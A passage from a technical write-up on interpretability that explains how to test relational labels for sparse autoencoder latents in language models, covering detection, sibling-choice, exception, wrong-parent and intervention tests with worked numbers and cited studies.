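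But only some latents give clear token lists. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* counts a latent as readable if its top tokens resemble each other and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. By this standard, an average of 24% of latents per layer were readable in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B, though these shares depend on hand-set thresholds. The share was lowest in the middle layers, where Gemma Scope's width series are, so most latents in those series would probably need example texts or a trained explainer.

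## Testing whether a relational label is right

Labeling a latent "Legal language: court citations" implies that it belongs with legal language and that, within legal language, it responds only to citations. Ordinary scores test the broad category well but barely test the restriction to citations.

### Why ordinary scores barely reward a restriction

The parent and child from the comparison of matching measures fire on 1,000 and 300 of a million tokens and share 285. We can treat them as the legal latent and the court-citation latent, give the child its parent's label, "Legal language", and assume that this label predicts the parent perfectly.

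Balanced accuracy averages the share of the child's tokens that a scorer accepts and the share of all other tokens that it rejects. With the parent's label, the scorer accepts 285 of the child's 300 tokens, or 95%. It wrongly accepts 715 of the other 999,700, so it rejects 99.93% of them:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95 + 0.9993) \approx 0.975$$

If "Legal language: court citations" picks out exactly the 285 shared tokens, its balanced accuracy is also 97.5%. Adding the correct restriction improves the score by less than 0.04 percentage points.

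But on the 1,000 tokens where the parent fires, the scorer accepts every token when given the label "Legal language", so it is right about the 285 citation tokens and wrong about the other 715. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, which is chance, compared with 100% when the label includes the restriction.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested how 18 evaluation metrics respond to labels that are too broad in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They took units in vision and language models, paired each with its correct concept, and then doubled the number of inputs that counted as examples of the concept by adding random ones. A good metric should give the broadened label a lower score. Balanced accuracy fell noticeably for only 54% of units, while F1, intersection over union and correlation each did so for more than 99%. The results were almost the same with real broader categories instead of random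 additions.

The failures came mostly from rare units. For the citation latent, doubling the label's scope would lower balanced accuracy by 0.00015, well below the 0.001 the team counted as noticeable.

A better metric does not solve the problem if the sample is wrong. Over the full million tokens, "Legal language" has an F1 of 0.44 for the citation latent, and the restricted label has 0.97. On a sample of 300 citation tokens and 300 random ones, both score about 0.97, because the random tokens include almost no legal language. Oikarinen and colleagues saw the same effect with correlation, which fell for only 60% of units when half the sample was strongly activating inputs and half was random ones.

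### Four tests for a relational label

A relational label therefore needs tests whose examples come from the latent's own family. No published study seems to have run all four tests below on language model latents, though several have tried parts of them.

| Test | What it compares | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within the parent's scope | Tokens where both latents fire and tokens where only the parent fires | A restriction that is missing, too broad or too narrow | A wrong parent; activity outside the parent's scope |
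| Sibling choice | The labels of several siblings, for one excerpt | Swapped or overlapping restrictions | Errors in parts of the parent's scope that no sibling covers |
| Exception check | New texts inside and just outside a stated exception | An exception that is false or too wide | Exceptions that the label leaves out |
| Wrong-parent control | The same restriction with another parent's name | A parent's name that adds nothing; clues in the examples | A wrong parent with a similar meaning |

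In detection within the parent's scope, the scorer receives the label and new excerpts on which the parent is active, and predicts which ones also activate the child. These excerpts should not overlap with the contrast set the explainer used, since a label can fit those examples by accident.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) come closest to this test in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. They choose negative sentences that resemble the activating ones, and report that these better expose overly broad explanations. But similar sentences, like the contrast images in the previous section, don't necessarily activate the parent.

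A comparison of a label with and without its restriction should use the same excerpts for both, because a new draw of examples can change a score more than the restriction does. Detection suits this comparison better than fuzzing. When van der Ben and colleagues only reworded labels, the intraclass correlation of fuzzing scores was 0.24 on Pythia-160M and 0.27 on a larger model, so a difference in fuzzing scores could easily come from wording rather than quality. Paulo and colleagues also note that a label can score well on fuzzing if it names the right tokens but not the right context. This matters for relational labels because their restriction is often a context, as in "the word 'special': in law enforcement titles".

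This test does not work for a fully absorbed child. The Texas latent from the previous section shares only three tokens with its parent, which is too few to score.

In the **sibling choice** test, the scorer receives an excerpt that activates one sibling and picks that sibling's label from a list. With five labels, random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

Leask and colleagues ran a related five-way test on their meta-SAE, using labels instead of excerpts. For each of 1,000 latents, they gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of the meta-latents that reconstruct it and asked the model to pick the latent's own label from five options. It was right 73% of the time. The labels of a latent's components, such as "famous people" and "German", therefore carry a good deal of information about the latent itself.

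However, the other four labels belonged to random latents, so the model might have to distinguish Einstein from rugby but seldom from another German physicist. If it rejected each wrong label independently, 73% accuracy overall would mean it rejected each one about 92% of the time. The model made some errors even with unrelated latents, and sibling latents would presumably cause more.

The test may also leak the answer, because the team wrote each meta-latent's label from all the latents that use it, including the one being tested. An average meta-latent helps reconstruct about 85 latents, so the effect is probably small, but the label of a rarely used meta-latent could reveal the answer. The result is good evidence that composed labels point to the right general area. It is much weaker evidence that they would separate a latent from its siblings, or that the latent fires where its component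 labels suggest. Repeating the test with siblings as the wrong options would be a simple improvement.

A restriction can also pass the sibling test and still be wrong, as "in the North" would for the Midwest latent.

**Exception check.** To test the label "US places, except Texas", one can write new texts about Texas and about nearby places such as Oklahoma and New Mexico. The parent should fire on the texts about other places and not on the Texas texts. A few activations on Texas texts would not refute the label, since the parent does fire on a few Texas tokens. If the parent doesn't fire on any of 50 independent Texas texts, the 95% upper limit on the share of such texts on which it fires is about 6%. It also helps to record how strongly the parent fires, because a partly absorbed parent may still fire on Texas texts, only more weakly.

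A language model can help search for counterexamples to a label. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) combine model-guided counterexamples with token insertion to test claims that certain latents represent reasoning. The same approach could show whether the word "Texas" is enough to stop the parent latent from firing or whether the text has to be about the state.

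A **wrong-parent control** changes only the parent's name in the label, such as from "US places: in the Midwest" to "Birds: in the Midwest", and rescores the label on the same excerpts. The score should fall. If it hardly changes, the restriction may be specific enough to identify the latent without the parent's name, or the scorer may be relying on something other than the label. Scoring a completely unrelated label helps distinguish these explanations, because it should score near chance unless the examples contain a clue.

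*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports such a clue in fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for GPT-2 small latents. The activating examples are 17 tokens long and centered on the strongest activation, so the ninth token is marked. In the non-activating examples, a random sampler places the marks. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked is right on almost every item and beats the language models that did the original scoring. On examples without this clue, shuffled labels scored near zero. A high fuzzing score from a test with the clue is therefore little evidence about the label, let alone about its parent.

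### How the scoring method affects specificity

Generation scoring reverses detection: a language model writes text to fit the label, and the test checks whether the latent fires on it. The table compares four labels for the citation latent. It assumes that a scorer applies each label perfectly, that 57 of the 285 shared tokens are Supreme Court citations, and that 200 of the parent's other tokens are contract clauses. The last column is for an ideal generation test, in which the model writes a random sample of what the label covers.

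| Label | Balanced accuracy, random tokens | Balanced accuracy, parent's tokens | Generated cases that activate the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal language | 97.5% | 50% | 28.5% |
| Legal language: court citations | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Legal language: Supreme Court citations | 59.5% | 60% | 100% |
| Legal language: contract clauses | 50% | 36% | 0% |

Detection on the parent's tokens penalizes labels that are too broad as well as labels that are too narrow. Detection on random tokens does not penalize the broad ones, and generation does not penalize the narrow ones. Oikarinen and colleagues also conclude that generation does not penalize narrow labels, using the example of a unit that responds to pets, for which "dog" gets as high a precision as "pet".

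In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026), Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues show that scoring methods can rank different labels highest for the same latent. They trained small adapters that let a language model describe a latent's decoder direction when they insert it into the model's input. For each latent in a Llama 3.3 70B dictionary, the adapter produced six candidate labels. The team selected the best candidate once by detection and once by generation, and the two choices often differed. The best labels for detection tended to be broad categories, while the best for generation tended to be specific cases within them.

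| Latent | Best label for detection | Best label for generation |
|---|---|---|
| 6603 | Technical and historical explanations of software and technology | Windows operating system release history and timeline |
| 10243 | Syntactic formatting patterns in programming languages | SIMD instruction patterns in assembly code |
| 6342 | Technical code documentation and explanatory text | A CMake variable that holds the path to a library or executable |

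For all three latents, the broad label had a detection F1 of at least 0.86, but none of the texts written from that label activated the latent. Every text written from the specific label activated the latent, although that label's F1 was at most 0.17.

These are among the ten most extreme cases that Pepper and colleagues found in 1,000 latents per adapter, so the typical gap must be smaller. They explain the gap by proposing that a latent has a core of concepts that activate it strongly, surrounded by related concepts that activate it less reliably. This is plausible, but a specific label that describes the core should also match some of the real activating excerpts, and the Windows label had an F1 of zero. The gap may be partly due to the scoring, which counted a generated text as a hit if the latent fired on it at all, so something incidental in the text could have produced a hit.

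These results are good evidence that the choice of score affects how specific a label is, but they do not show that the specific label is right. Image models have the same problem. Bouanani and colleagues describe a unit that responds to cartons, and one of their tests compares its activation on images generated from a label with its activation on random images. The label "cat in carton" could pass that test even though the cat is irrelevant. A sensible rule for relational labels is to choose the restriction by detection within the parent's scope and use generation as a second check.

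### Three errors that produce the same low score

A poor score on these tests can have several causes. The match may be wrong, so that the child belongs to another parent or to none. The restriction may be wrong even though the match is right. Or the latent may have no clear meaning, in which case no label will score well. The following checks help to distinguish these causes.

| Check | Wrong match | Wrong restriction | No clear meaning |
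|---|---|---|---|
| Do the latent's examples belong together? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the match hold on new text? | Usually not | Yes | Either |
| Does another parent improve the score? | Yes, if a better one exists | Little | Little |
| Does another restriction improve the score? | Little | Yes | Little |
| What to do | Match again | Rewrite the restriction | Mark the latent as unclear |

It makes sense to check the latent itself first, because if it is incoherent, no choice of parent will make the label right. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes intruder detection, a test that needs no label. A person or a language model sees several texts that activate the latent and one that does not, and has to find the odd one out. Across 56 latents, human accuracy had a correlation of 0.50 with detection F1, so a latent can do well on one and badly on the other.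 Intruders were easier to find when the other texts activated the latent strongly, so the test should also include weaker activations.

Even if a label passes its test, the latent may not reflect something the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for trained dictionaries.

A bad label can also make a clear latent look unclear. One latent in the Llama 3.3 70B dictionary shared a label about completing a code snippet with 50 other latents, and only 2% of texts written from that label activated it. When the label was "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", 100% of the texts activated it. In a smaller Llama model, Pepper and colleagues found 30 latents out of 4,541 for which texts written from the existing label and its paraphrases never activated the latent in ten attempts,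 while texts written from one of the adapter's labels activated it every time. Such cases are rare, but they are a reason to try several labels before giving up on a latent.

The next step is to check the match without using labels, by measuring coverage on new text and testing whether the parent's direction helps to represent the child's concept, as in the reconstruction condition described earlier. Grandien and colleagues expect a parent's children to resemble each other, though they tested this only on images, so a child that is unlike all its siblings is worth matching again. If the match holds, one can keep the parent fixed and try other restrictions on the same excerpts.

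Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, offer a more automated way to diagnose ordinary labels. They use four scores:

- Clarity measures whether texts written from the label activate the unit more than random texts do.
- Responsiveness measures whether natural texts that fit the label activate it more than those that do not.
- Purity measures whether the strongest activations all fit the label.
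- Faithfulness measures whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write about the labeled concept.

One unit fired on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was "belt". Clarity was low because texts about ordinary belts did not activate the unit, while responsiveness and purity were high. This suggests that the unit is coherent but its label is imprecise. Another unit's label described its main concept correctly, but purity was low because the unit also responded to unrelated things.

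The patterns are helpful but not decisive. In a third case, an overly broad label had low responsiveness and purity, unlike "belt", which was also too broad. The high scores for "belt" may have the same cause as the 97.5% for "Legal language", since few natural texts mention belts of any kind. None of the four scores involves a parent, so they would not detect a wrong match.

### Testing claims about effects

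All the tests so far, except faithfulness, check when a latent fires, but some latents are easier to describe by what they make the model write. Paulo and colleagues found one in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The texts that activate it share no simple pattern, and its label had a detection score of only 0.6. Someone judging the latent only by its inputs could easily conclude that it has no clear meaning.

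A label that better describes the inputs that activate a feature does not necessarily better describe the feature's effects on the output. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, He and colleagues compared Neuronpedia's default labels with labels from GPT-5. The GPT-5 labels raised the score for describing activating inputs from 62.7 to 77.0, but raised the score for describing effects on the output only from 62.7 to 63.3.

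A claim about effects therefore needs an intervention. Paulo and colleagues generate one text normally and another with the latent artificially active, then measure how much more probable a language model finds the label after reading the second text. If $z$ is the label, $g$ the normal text and $i$ the text with the intervention, the score is the average over prompts of

$$\log p(z \mid i) - \log p(z \mid g)$$

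Scores are compared only between interventions of the same strength, because a strong enough intervention can make the model repeat a few words, and almost any latent would then be easy to describe. Strength is measured by how far the intervention shifts the model's predictions.

Puri and colleagues calculate faithfulness differently. They try several strengths and divide the largest increase in the share of outputs containing the concept by the largest possible increase. If the share is 10% with the latent switched off and 55% at the best strength, faithfulness is 0.45/0.90, or 0.5. Since the best strength can differ between latents, this measure is less suitable for comparing a parent with its child.

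For a relational label, the comparison should include both the parent and child latents, strengthened equally. If "Legal language: court citations" also describes the latents' effects, strengthening the parent should produce several kinds of legal text, and strengthening the child should produce mostly citations. If both produce the same mixture, "court citations" may still correctly describe when the child fires, but the label should not be used to describe the child's effect.

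Absorption labels need a different intervention. The label "US places: Texas (missing from parent)" suggests that the Texas latent also carries the information that Texas is in the United States. To test this, one could give the model a question about a Texas city that depends on knowing the city's country, then switch off the Texas latent and its parent separately. If the label is right, switching off the Texas latent should make the correct answer less likely, while switching off the parent should change little. If neither has much effect, another latent may carry the country information, or the model may not need it at that token.
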